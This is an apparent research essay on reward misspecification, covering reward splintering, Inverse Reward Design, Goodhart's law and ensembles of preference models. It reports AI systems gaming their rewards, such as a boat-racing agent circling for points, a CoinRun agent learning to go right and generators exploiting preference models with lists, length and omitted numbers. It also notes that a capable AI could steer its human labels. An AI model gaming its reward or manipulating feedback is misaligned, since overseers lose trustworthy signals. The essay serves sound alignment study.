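The check has to use the original training data. Suppose the machine first enters the wider world with only a colour camera. "Count red" carries over unambiguously. If the machine then gets a texture sensor, its current reward clearly counts red, furred objects, so a check against that reward raises no alarm, although no human ever chose red over smooth. Something similar could happen if a developer trained a new preference model on an older model's scores, because the new training data would contain definite scores for cases on which people had given no opinion.

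*Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay that develops the idea, proposes a way to measure the problem. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from R on the labelled data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the highest expected reward an agent could get by pursuing r. The measure is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term is what the agent could achieve if it could pursue each candidate separately, and the second is what it can achieve with one plan for all of them. Suppose "count red" and "count smooth" each have a weight of one half, and the agent must choose between a delivery with 70 red objects and 50 smooth ones and a delivery with 50 red and 70 smooth. It could score 70 on each candidate separately, but either delivery averages 60, so the measure is 70 − 60 = 10. If a third delivery has 70 of each, the measure falls to zero,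 because that delivery scores 70 on both candidates.

Above some threshold, the machine should become cautious, for example by choosing plans that are acceptable under every candidate, or ask a human, ideally about a case on which the candidates disagree. Armstrong argues that splintering provides a signal that other cautious designs lack. For example, quantilizers limit how hard a system optimises, but don't indicate when to tighten the limit. However, the formula provides no way to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a given rate, so it can't supply the tolerance or the confidence level that a domain statement has to include.

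The essay also points out that an agent can cause splintering through its own actions. Suppose an AI police officer is rewarded for enforcing laws that stay fixed during training. If the AI becomes powerful enough to influence what the law says, "enforce the law" no longer has one obvious meaning. Reinforcement learning with a preference model carries a similar risk, because the generator changes which texts the preference model has to score.

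### Preferences that nobody has settled

Asking a human only helps if the human has an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. The factory worker may know that she wants palladium and used colour only to recognise it, in which case one question would settle the matter.

Armstrong illustrates the other kind with an imagined AI chief executive trained to raise a company's share price. It develops semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders now own rare and helpful companions. It is hard to work out whether the shareholders are better off, but most people know roughly what they would need to find out. But most people have never considered whether it is acceptable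 to make such creatures, and their answer may depend on whether someone first compares the bears to pets or to slaves.

In Armstrong's terms, only the machine's reward splinters in the factory example, but in the bears example the human's splinters too. The machine may not be able to tell these situations apart, because in both it finds several natural refactorings that disagree. A developer could ask the same question in several wordings. If the answers changed, that would suggest the preference isn't settled, but consistent answers wouldn't prove that it is.

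Human feedback also has a domain of validity. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI that can predict which reward humans will endorse after each question effectively chooses its own reward when it chooses what to ask. People could label some questions as manipulative and train the AI to avoid them, but a sufficiently capable AI could predict and influence those labels too. The essay accepts that human advice would then teach the AI nothing, and that the AI would have to extend its goal by its own judgement, with extra caution.

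### How much depends on the word "natural"

If refactorings did not have to be natural, every change would splinter every reward. Suppose the factory receives one more ordinary rube. The rewards "count red objects" and "count red objects except the new one" give the same count on the whole training batch but different counts once the new rube arrives. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for science with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

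Daniel Filan pressed this point in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The blockchain that records Bitcoin payments reaches a new record length almost every day. A person's behaviour so far fits two goals equally well: having a high bank balance, or having a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Once the chain reaches that length, a cautious compromise can't help, because the two goals are exact opposites.

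Armstrong replied that the strange goal is more complex, although he didn't want to rely on complexity. He also suggested that strange goals might cancel out, since for every one that reverses at some point, another doubles. Filan objected that a goal and its opposite average to zero, so the ordinary goal might cancel out too. Armstrong then compared the problem to induction in science, where people also need some prior belief about which patterns will continue. He added that known human values don't suddenly reverse for no reason, and that people would say they don't want theirs to.

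Those last two points are convincing, but they rely on what people already know about human values. This is hard to avoid, because Armstrong's earlier result with Mindermann showed that simplicity can't be used to tell whether someone loves or hates tea. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between cases matter, and the domain depends on that decision. Chemists face a milder version of this problem when they choose the features that define an applicability domain, but they can check their choice against toxicity tests.

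Ruling out unnatural exceptions can also be a mistake. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The machine should leave these two alone, so the correct rule includes the kind of exception that the naturalness requirement is meant to exclude.

Unlabeled new data can reduce the number of candidates that need attention. In Armstrong's example, each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see the top and bottom digits as two features, but every curve of every digit predicts the label equally well. If new images show a zero above a one, the machine has to separate top from bottom. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, it has to separate left from right. This removes candidates that never give different answers in practice. It doesn't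 remove rules that depend on the date, because new data always arrive later than the training data.

### Cases the alarm would miss

Another commenter thought that measures of uncertainty prevent many failures but doubted that any could catch every bad case. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in automating what the machine does after it detects a bad case.

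The same commenter gave the example of a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs. A white cat is outside its training conditions but adds no new feature to its model. Armstrong's definition can describe this as an enlargement of E. But the classifier may have learned to use colour alone, and it will then confidently call the cat a dog.

F is also difficult to use in practice, because learning in most neural networks changes the numbers inside a fixed structure and never adds an entry to a list of features. A preference model is such a network, so someone has to supply the candidate features, and a feature that isn't on the list can't trigger the alarm. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said the formalism was so general that it was easy to construct toy cases in which extending a concept works and others in which it fails. He wasn't sure it was useful except as a thinking tool,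 and saw the question as mainly one for experiments.

### A penalty that vanishes when it is needed

Armstrong also considered features that never vary in training. If all the happy and sad people in the training data are human, a machine that learns to increase happiness has no reason to object to replacing them with cheerful robots. He suggested using the model's own probabilities to keep the machine near familiar conditions, with the formula

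(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e)

where max R is the highest reward in the training environments. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and very negative for unlikely environments, so the formula is meant to penalise strangeness. One option is to add it to the ordinary reward.

The first factor is zero when the reward is at its training maximum, so the penalty disappears at the high rewards that optimisation pushes towards. Suppose the highest training reward is 10. A familiar environment with a reward of 9 and a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.7, for a total of 8.3. A bizarre one with a reward of 10 and a probability of one in a million has no penalty, so its total is 10 and the machine chooses it. If an equally improbable environment has a reward of 11, the first factor is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus of 13.8.

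Removing the first factor would fix this example, because the familiar environment would still total 8.3 while the bizarre one would drop to −3.8. But a penalty on everything unusual is very restrictive. Armstrong notes that it would fail on any task after the training period, because later dates never appeared in training, and would penalise people with characteristics absent from the data. He suggests specifying which features may vary, which again requires someone to decide what matters. He offered the formula as one possibility among many, so its failure doesn't rule out better ones.

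### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already built a working method on a similar principle. They treat a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it.

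The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would truly value in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The constant β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward function she wrote. Suppose the robot starts out believing that a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to her. The training environment has no lava, so she would have been equally likely to write this function in all three cases. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, although it does learn about grass and dirt.

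Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each plan by the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes around the lava. Uncertainty alone wouldn't protect the robot. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is zero, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross the lava whenever that route was shorter.

They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. One version closely resembled the rube problem. Two sensors always agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported a target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice cared about, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

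In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers, and nobody had defined a feature for lava. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward literally. When the reward was calculated directly from the raw numbers, it did almost as well as in the easier versions. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which left the robot little to be uncertain about. A few summary features may therefore not be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs.

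Inverse Reward Design builds a domain into the reward, because the robot relies on Alice's reward function only where the plausible true rewards agree. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an extremely cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The candidates must also include something close to the true reward, and the linear rewards they used probably wouldn't include it if each terrain were represented only by its colour values. They also assumed that designers make simple, independent errors, and left systematic biases for later work.

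Planning for the worst case raises another problem for preference models, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its predictions. Suppose one candidate model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 101 and 102. If we take the lower score for each answer, the first answer ranks higher. If we first subtract 200 from the second model's scores, the second answer ranks higher. Taking the lowest score is therefore cautious only if the models' scores share a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for their robot and found that the average features from training worked best, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

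### From formalism to experiment

Armstrong and his collaborators' remedy for splintering is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction without experiments, gives the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, and a police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Brain death replaced the old definition, but it may splinter too if doctors learn to repair brains. The paper also describes a real image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.

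*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a simple platform game. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. A standard agent was trained on 100,000 levels and then tested with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but mostly by accident. A crude policy that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. In one level, the coin lay behind the standard agent, which jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

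Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand side. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. In another version, a human looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin. After further training on that candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

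This succeeds at getting the right interpretation onto the list, which Armstrong told AXRP is harder than choosing it. He also said that asking a human is only a stopgap for current systems. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) also searches for alternative interpretations, by training models to rely on different features. It reports that several earlier methods fail when a misleading feature matches the label perfectly. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this match by the share of cases in which the misleading rule and the true rule agree. If the factory worker wants redness, the share for "smooth" is 1 in the training batch and 0.8 in the next one.

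The CoinRun result is still narrow. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked for the company Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues compared it with the standard agent and the crude policy, but not with other ways of generating candidates. They also did not train an agent on the new levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how many coins were missed because they were hard to reach. One game with two obvious interpretations is weak evidence for their claim that the method could scale to a full solution.

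The success rate could be calculated only because the game records whether the agent got the coin. A similar method might find that a preference model's scores fit two interpretations, "accurate" and "cites sources", and a labeller could choose between them. But a developer couldn't calculate how often the chosen interpretation was right on new text without an independent record of which answers people would prefer.

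## Can agreement among several models mark the domain?

Without an independent record of what people prefer, a developer could compare models with each other. *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner's sequence of essays about AI systems that learn human values, describes two ways to define a model's domain of validity. The domain could be stated in a disclaimer that comes with the model, like a note that Newtonian mechanics fails above a tenth of the speed of light. Or it could be the region where many reasonable models of the same person roughly agree about what that person prefers, with trust falling gradually as the models diverge.

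A disclaimer about where a model is valid is easy to use, but someone has to know what it should say. Agreement between models can be calculated without that knowledge. For example, an engineer who had both Newton's formula for momentum and the relativistic one, but did not know which was right, could have kept to low speeds, where the two nearly match.

### Agreement about preferences

Steiner's definition requires the models to agree about what the person wants, which is different from agreeing about what the person will do. Suppose Tom picks up his phone whenever it buzzes. In one model he enjoys the messages, and in another he has a habit he would like to lose. Both models predict that he will pick it up the next time it buzzes, and both imply that he would want to hear that his daughter is in hospital. They disagree about whether he would want an assistant to double his alerts. The domain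 therefore includes the hospital message but not the extra alerts, although neither model has made a wrong prediction.

Conversely, two models may disagree about whether Tom will cook or order a pizza after a long day, yet agree that he would rather eat a home-cooked meal. An assistant that cooks for him doesn't need to know which prediction is right.

This distinction is a problem for preference models because their scores predict behaviour. If ten models trained on the same comparisons all favour a confident answer, the developer learns that they all predict labellers would pick it, but not whether labellers value confidence or are misled by it. To apply Steiner's definition, the developer would also need models that interpret the same picks differently, and more comparisons of the same kind won't produce them. One model might treat the taste for confidence as a preference, for example,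 and another might treat it as a mistake.

### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a useful measure tends to stop being useful when people optimise for it. A school judged on a 100-question test may end up teaching those 100 answers and little else. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. In the regressional kind, the option with the highest measured score often has a score inflated by luck. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation leads to unusual conditions in which the measure and the goal are no longer correlated.

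Steiner calls the usual version of Goodhart's law Absolute Goodhart, because it compares a measure with people's true values. This version leaves little hope for an AI that learns values, since what it learns is another imperfect measure and nobody can look up the true values to correct it. Steiner denies that people have a unique set of true values and instead proposes Relative Goodhart, which compares one model of what people want with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they talk a question through. In this version, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others.

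The two versions lead to the same verdict in easy cases. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The boat went round in circles collecting power-ups, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Any sensible model of the programmers implies that they wanted it to race. The versions differ when there is no obvious answer. Under relative Goodhart, an AI fails if it resolves a conflict between someone's preferences in a way that person would object to, even if there was no correct resolution.

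Steiner sees a large opportunity in comparing models only with other models, because nothing in such a comparison is unknowable. If ten models score an answer, anyone can indeed calculate the spread. But a small spread supports only a claim such as "all ten models are within half a point of each other". It doesn't support "the model is right on at least 80% of pairs", because the models may share an error. Steiner could reply that on deep questions about values, models can't be accurate or inaccurate in any further sense. But a model's prediction of what a majority of British home cooks choose can be right or wrong, even if all the models agree on it.

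### The thousand-point meal

In Steiner's example, an AI looking for the best meal has ten models of someone's tastes. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000. The AI's choice depends on how it combines the ratings. The table compares four rules for doing so, using two invented alternatives, a good dinner that all ten models rate 7 and a dull one that all ten rate 1.

| Rule | Score of the strange meal | Choice between it and the good dinner | Choice between it and the dull dinner |
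|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | Strange meal | Strange meal |
| Median | 2 | Good dinner | Strange meal |
| Minimum | 2 | Good dinner | Strange meal |
| Mean less one standard deviation | about −198 | Good dinner | Dull dinner |

Under the mean, one model outweighs the other nine, and no dinner rated on the normal scale could compete. The last rule picks the dull dinner even though every model rates the strange meal higher, because it penalises disagreement and the one very high rating raises the standard deviation to 299. Steiner might accept this, since he suggests penalising even favourable disagreement. A rating of 1,000 could mean that the meal is outside the range where the models work, in which case the nine ratings of 2 are doubtful too. But then the rule is selecting familiar meals, which aren't always good.

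The median and the minimum lead to the same choice here only because the unusual rating is high. Suppose nine models rate a meal 8 and the tenth rates it −1,000, perhaps because only the tenth accounts for a nut allergy. The median is 8, so an AI using the median serves this meal instead of the good dinner. The mean is −92.8 and the minimum is −1,000, so either rule would reject it.

### Does caution require that there is no true answer?

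Steiner favours rules that give more weight to the pessimistic models, but argues that this makes sense only if the AI isn't trying to find out which model is true. If one of the ten were true, the AI's uncertainty would be like uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. A Bayesian would multiply each rating by the probability that its model is true and add up the results. A 10% chance of 1,000 is worth 100, so refusing it for a certain 7 would be a mistake. *AISC team report* (2023) agrees that maximising expected utility is always best for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function, but adds that some agents do much worse if their initial probabilities are wrong.

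Steiner's argument is too strong, because someone who believes that one model is true still has reasons to refuse the meal. One reason is that the tenth model's ratings may just be on a larger scale. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) defends Bayesian averaging only when the candidate rewards have first been put on a common scale. If we divide all of the tenth model's ratings by 100, so that its top rating is 10, the strange meal averages 2.8 and the good dinner about 6.3, so the Bayesian chooses the good dinner.

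Risk aversion can also justify refusal, depending on what the ratings measure. If they measure enjoyment, 1,000 units may be worth much less than 500 times what 2 units are worth. Averaging the square roots of the ratings still favors the strange meal, by 4.4 to 2.6, but averaging their logarithms favors the good dinner, by 1.9 to 1.3. If the ratings instead measure how much each outcome is worth overall, they already include any diminishing returns, and a further correction would count those twice.

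Armstrong thinks that much of the fear of extreme optimisation comes from leaving out diminishing returns. In his example, a robot can collect reward on a left-hand or a right-hand square, but doesn't know which one counts. Suppose it gives the left a probability of 51%. If each turn on the correct square is worth one point, the best plan is to stay on the left forever, since crossing over wastes a turn. If n turns on the correct square are instead worth √n points, 100 turns on the left are worth 5.1 points in expectation, while splitting them between the two squares gives about 7, so the robot hedges even though it is an ordinary Bayesian.

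The optimiser's curse gives a further reason. When an AI picks the option with the highest of many uncertain estimates, that estimate is probably too high, and options with large errors are the most likely to be picked by mistake. Suppose meals average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The AI estimates a familiar meal at 7, with an error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one at 9, with an error of 3. If the errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to 6.6 and the second to 5.4, so the familiar meal is the better choice. This correction isn't general pessimism, since it would raise an unfamiliar meal's estimate from 1 to 4.6.

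An AI that can't do the full Bayesian calculation needs a rougher correction. Dearnaley, in *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, recommends subtracting from each estimate a number of standard deviations that grows with the number of options. Among 40 options with independent, normally distributed errors, about one will be overestimated by at least two standard deviations, so he subtracts two. For 200,000 options he subtracts five, although the same reasoning gives about 4.4. The correction changes the choice only if some estimates are more uncertain than others. Because the correction grows with the number of options, the thousand-point meal's rating is more suspicious if the AI found the meal by searching a million recipes for the highest average than if a friend suggested it.

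The Bayesian argument for averaging also assumes that the AI's list of models and their probabilities are good enough. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that mixing several slightly wrong utility functions is much safer than using one of them. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the correct function has a weight of 0.1. An option that scores 0 on the correct function and 1 on all the others has a weighted average of 0.9 and beats one that scores 0.85 on every function. In the worst case, the correct function is safe from being sacrificed completely only if its weight is more than one half, because the others can then never gain enough to make up for the loss. Demski acknowledges that real candidates would overlap more than this, since they all have to fit the same evidence.

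Demski thinks calibration would help with regressional error. If options that a learner had valued above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would lower its estimates for such options. But this requires finding out what the options were worth, and for preferences that record is missing. Calibration also gives no guarantee about extreme values that the learner has rarely encountered.

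Caution is reasonable on both views, but for different reasons. If one model is true, the AI should be cautious only until it knows which one, and offering the person a spoonful of the strange meal would be a good way to find out. If several models are equally acceptable, more evidence may never make them agree.

The absence of a true answer doesn't require caution either. If every reasonable model is acceptable, someone could conclude that the AI may serve any meal that one of them ranks first, including the strange one. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* compares three kinds of view about how people should act when what they ought to do is indeterminate, not merely unknown. Steiner reaches caution by adding the claim that people don't want to be put in situations where models of them disagree. He also believes that no hidden paradise exists in such situations, because the idea of having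 preferences breaks down there. This is plausible for very strange futures, but less so for food, since people often come to love things that nothing in their past would have predicted.

Philosophers haven't settled whether true values exist. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) argues that confusion or uncertainty is currently the right attitude to the nature of values. A developer would therefore do better to base the case for caution on common scales and estimation error than on a theory of what values are.

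### Deciding which models are reasonable

Both the domain and the average depend on which models someone chooses to include. If the list includes a model with every preference reversed, like the one in which Ann loves coffee and always orders tea, it will disagree with the original model about every pair of options that are not tied, leaving the domain empty. Adding 990 slightly varied copies of the nine models that dislike the strange meal would lower the meal's average from 101.8 to about 3, although nobody would have learned anything about the meal.

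Steiner wants models that treat people as having goals and that predict a lot for their size. These criteria are meant to exclude models in which a person wants whatever they do, or wants to obey the laws of physics. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that prediction and simplicity can't exclude the reversed model. Steiner therefore also relies on meta-preferences, people's preferences about how others should model them and resolve their conflicts. Most people, for example, regard some of their habits as addictions and don't want an assistant to treat those habits as goals.

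The AI has to learn these meta-preferences from what people say and do, so it needs a model of people before it can find out which model they want it to use. Suppose Tom resolves every January to use his phone less, and fails every February. An AI that starts by trusting what people say will conclude that he wants it to go by his resolutions, while one that starts by trusting habits will conclude that he doesn't mean them, so each will confirm its own starting assumption.

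In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay of the sequence, Steiner accepts the circularity and argues that people can want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without any deep justification. He also acknowledges that the outcome of the learning depends on its starting point. His defence is good for someone choosing how their own phone should treat them, but weaker for a preference model that shapes answers for millions of people, because its developer chooses the starting point for all of them. A domain statement based on agreement should at least specify which models were compared and who selected them.

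A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that the list doesn't have to include a person's actual preferences, as long as some model on it would veto everything the person would veto. This weaker requirement suits the minimum rule well. But nobody can check it without knowing what the person would veto, and if the list is long enough to be safe, its models may veto nearly everything.

### Comparing preferences across world-models

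Agreement is hard to define when models describe the world differently. Steiner gives the example of a person who likes dancing and the taste of sugar. One model divides life into activities, such as dancing or taking the bus. Another divides it into brief sensations and has no entry for dancing. An AI that added up pleasant sensations might conclude that the person should stay at home and eat sugar continuously, which almost nobody wants. Steiner regards comparing preferences across such models as an open problem.

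Moral philosophers face a similar puzzle. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, asks whether letting five people die is as bad according to utilitarianism as killing one person is according to Kantianism. Anyone who wants to maximise expected moral value across both theories needs an answer. Harman avoids the puzzle by rejecting the view that we should maximise expected moral value, but an AI that combines several models can't avoid it that way.

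Common scales are a partial solution. The mean needs only a shared unit, but the cautious rules also need a shared zero point, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a reference point for their robot. A developer could avoid both requirements by counting how many models prefer each answer. In the meal example, nine out of ten prefer the good dinner, whatever scale the tenth uses. But a model that scores a meal very low because of the nut allergy would then count as only one vote.

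### When every option is new

Steiner wouldn't trust his own judgement of bizarre situations, particularly ones that someone selected because his reactions to them were odd. He would want an AI to examine such situations and then avoid them. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* agreed about the selected cases, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. In those cases, the AI can't stay inside the domain.

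*Arguments for moral indefinability* gives a reason to expect this problem to be common. Principles that people developed in ordinary life may not give useful or even consistent answers to very new problems, and many current moral questions involve far more people or far more extreme trade-offs. People can adjust their principles to fit these questions, but the adjusted principles may conflict with intuitions that work well in ordinary life.

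If every available plan is outside the domain, a graded measure still lets the AI choose one on which the models disagree less. It can also choose a plan that people could later reverse. Beren (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues*, develops a more ambitious version of reversibility. His AI would protect a minimum level of welfare and preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, rather than pursue a final account of the good. Such an AI would need to know less about future preferences. But "welfare" and "institution" are also present-day concepts, and models that agree on them now may disagree once there are digital minds or governments run by AI.

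Developers of today's chatbots are in an easier position. If their models disagree about a new kind of answer, they can usually leave it out of training or ask people about it.

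## What does agreement among models fail to show?

If two models score an answer 7 and 5 on the same scale, at least one of them is off by at least 1. Agreement is harder to interpret, because ten models that have learned the same mistake agree as closely as ten models that are right. Comparing models with each other won't reveal a shared error, meaning a mistake that all of them make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a short proof of this and works out what disagreement does measure.

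### Two sets of true qualities, one set of scores

Suppose several models, which Afrin and Shihab call judges, score responses to the same prompt on a common scale. Judge j's score for response a is

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

where q(a) is the response's true quality, b_j is a constant by which the judge is too generous or too harsh on this prompt, and e_j(a) is the rest of the judge's error. Because b_j absorbs the average error, e_j averages zero over the responses that the generator might write.

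Now take any function h that also averages zero over those responses. Add it to true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

q′(a) = q(a) + h(a)  and  e′_j(a) = e_j(a) − h(a)

The two changes cancel, so every judge's score for every response stays the same. The new errors still average zero, so the new qualities satisfy every assumption the old ones did. Nobody can tell from the scores which set of qualities is correct. Adding judges or responses doesn't help, because the cancellation happens in each score separately.

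For example, suppose a generator writes A and B equally often, and all the judges score A at 7 and B at 5. If the true qualities are 7 and 5, the judges have made no error. If the true qualities are 5.5 and 6.5, every judge overrates A by 1.5 and underrates B by 1.5 (h is −1.5 for A and +1.5 for B). All the judges choose A in both cases, but B is better in the second.

This trade-off is like the one Armstrong and Mindermann found between a person's goals and mistakes, and it can be resolved in the same way, by bringing in something other than the data. Afrin and Shihab mention two options. One is an anchor, which is evidence about quality from outside the models being checked. The other is an assumption about the structure of the errors. For instance, if a developer assumes that length has nothing to do with quality, then a preference for length in every judge counts as a shared error. The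 scores can't confirm that assumption, so somebody has to know it already.

### How much averaging removes

Developers often average the scores of several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of J errors is J variances of σ² plus J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so

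Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging five judges reduces the variance to a fifth of one judge's. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 of one judge's. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance by n, so these five are equivalent to 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent judges. In general, J judges are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ still at 0.6, 100 judges are equivalent to about 1.66, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

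A developer can't observe the mean error but can observe disagreement, D, which is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. For any list of numbers, the average square equals the square of the mean plus the average squared distance from the mean. If we apply this to the errors of judges who have the same constant b, we get

σ² = Var(mean error) + average D

Average D is therefore σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, or 0.32σ² in the example. Disagreement measures exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. The other 0.68σ² stays in the average score and doesn't contribute to disagreement.

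A shared error can make the worse of two panels look more trustworthy. Suppose five judges share an error with variance 1, and each adds an independent error with variance 0.1. Their average disagreement is 0.08, and the variance of their mean error is 1.02. Five judges on a second panel share no error, but each has an independent error with variance 2. Their average disagreement is 1.6, twenty times as high, but the variance of their mean error is only 0.4.

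Disagreement could still be a useful warning if judges tended to disagree on the same inputs where they shared errors, perhaps because those inputs are difficult. The algebra doesn't rule this out, so it would need to be tested by experiment.

### Ensembles of preference models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among models predicts error. They first trained one model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as correct so that they could measure error. They then trained ensembles, or groups of models, to judge summaries using labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and only 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

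In another test, Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to select 4,096 human comparisons for its own training. Selecting those on which its members disagreed most worked no better than selecting at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar, because each had started as a copy of the same pretrained language model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success with ensembles that score pessimistically. A preference model with 7 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, stood in for people and labelled pairs of responses. In one condition, they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They trained five much smaller models on the same labels with different random seeds, then used the ensemble to select the best of up to 12,500 responses.

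With the flipped labels, the ensembles' choices scored up to about 75% higher on the gold model than those of a typical single model. Averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score prevented it, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a second, small penalty for moving away from the original generator. A single model needed this second penalty to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

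This is good evidence that pessimism protects against errors that the members don't share. The lowest score is safe whenever at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model passes on to the models it trains. If the gold model overrates long answers and all five small models learn to do the same, the result still counts as a success. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar benefits from a design that needs less computation, in which one network produces three scores. It also uses a larger preference model as the truth, so it has the same limitation.

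### Five exploits that ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and made their ensembles more diverse. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 preference models for each task and model size. They also added a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Without this term, each model's scores could be shifted by an arbitrary constant, so the lowest of several models' scores would be meaningless.

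The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Ensembles of preference models worked better when their members didn't share pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger preference model to compare selected summaries with ordinary ones. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single preference model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't. Because the larger model had learned from the same data as the ensembles, they also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but its judgments showed more over-optimisation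 in reinforcement learning. The larger preference model had apparently missed some errors because it made the same ones.

By inspecting the outputs, the researchers then found five habits that generators had picked up in reinforcement learning and that ensembles did not prevent:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
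- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied much more from the post. The longest sequence of characters that they had in common with it doubled.
- Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which avoids the risk of getting them wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to every member of the ensemble giving higher scores to answers with these habits. That explanation fits four of the habits better than it fits the lists. When they trained a generator against each of the five members separately, lists rose to about half of the answers for only three members. Their example ensemble also averaged the members' scores, so a more cautious rule might have limited the lists, though it could not have stopped a habit that every member rewarded.

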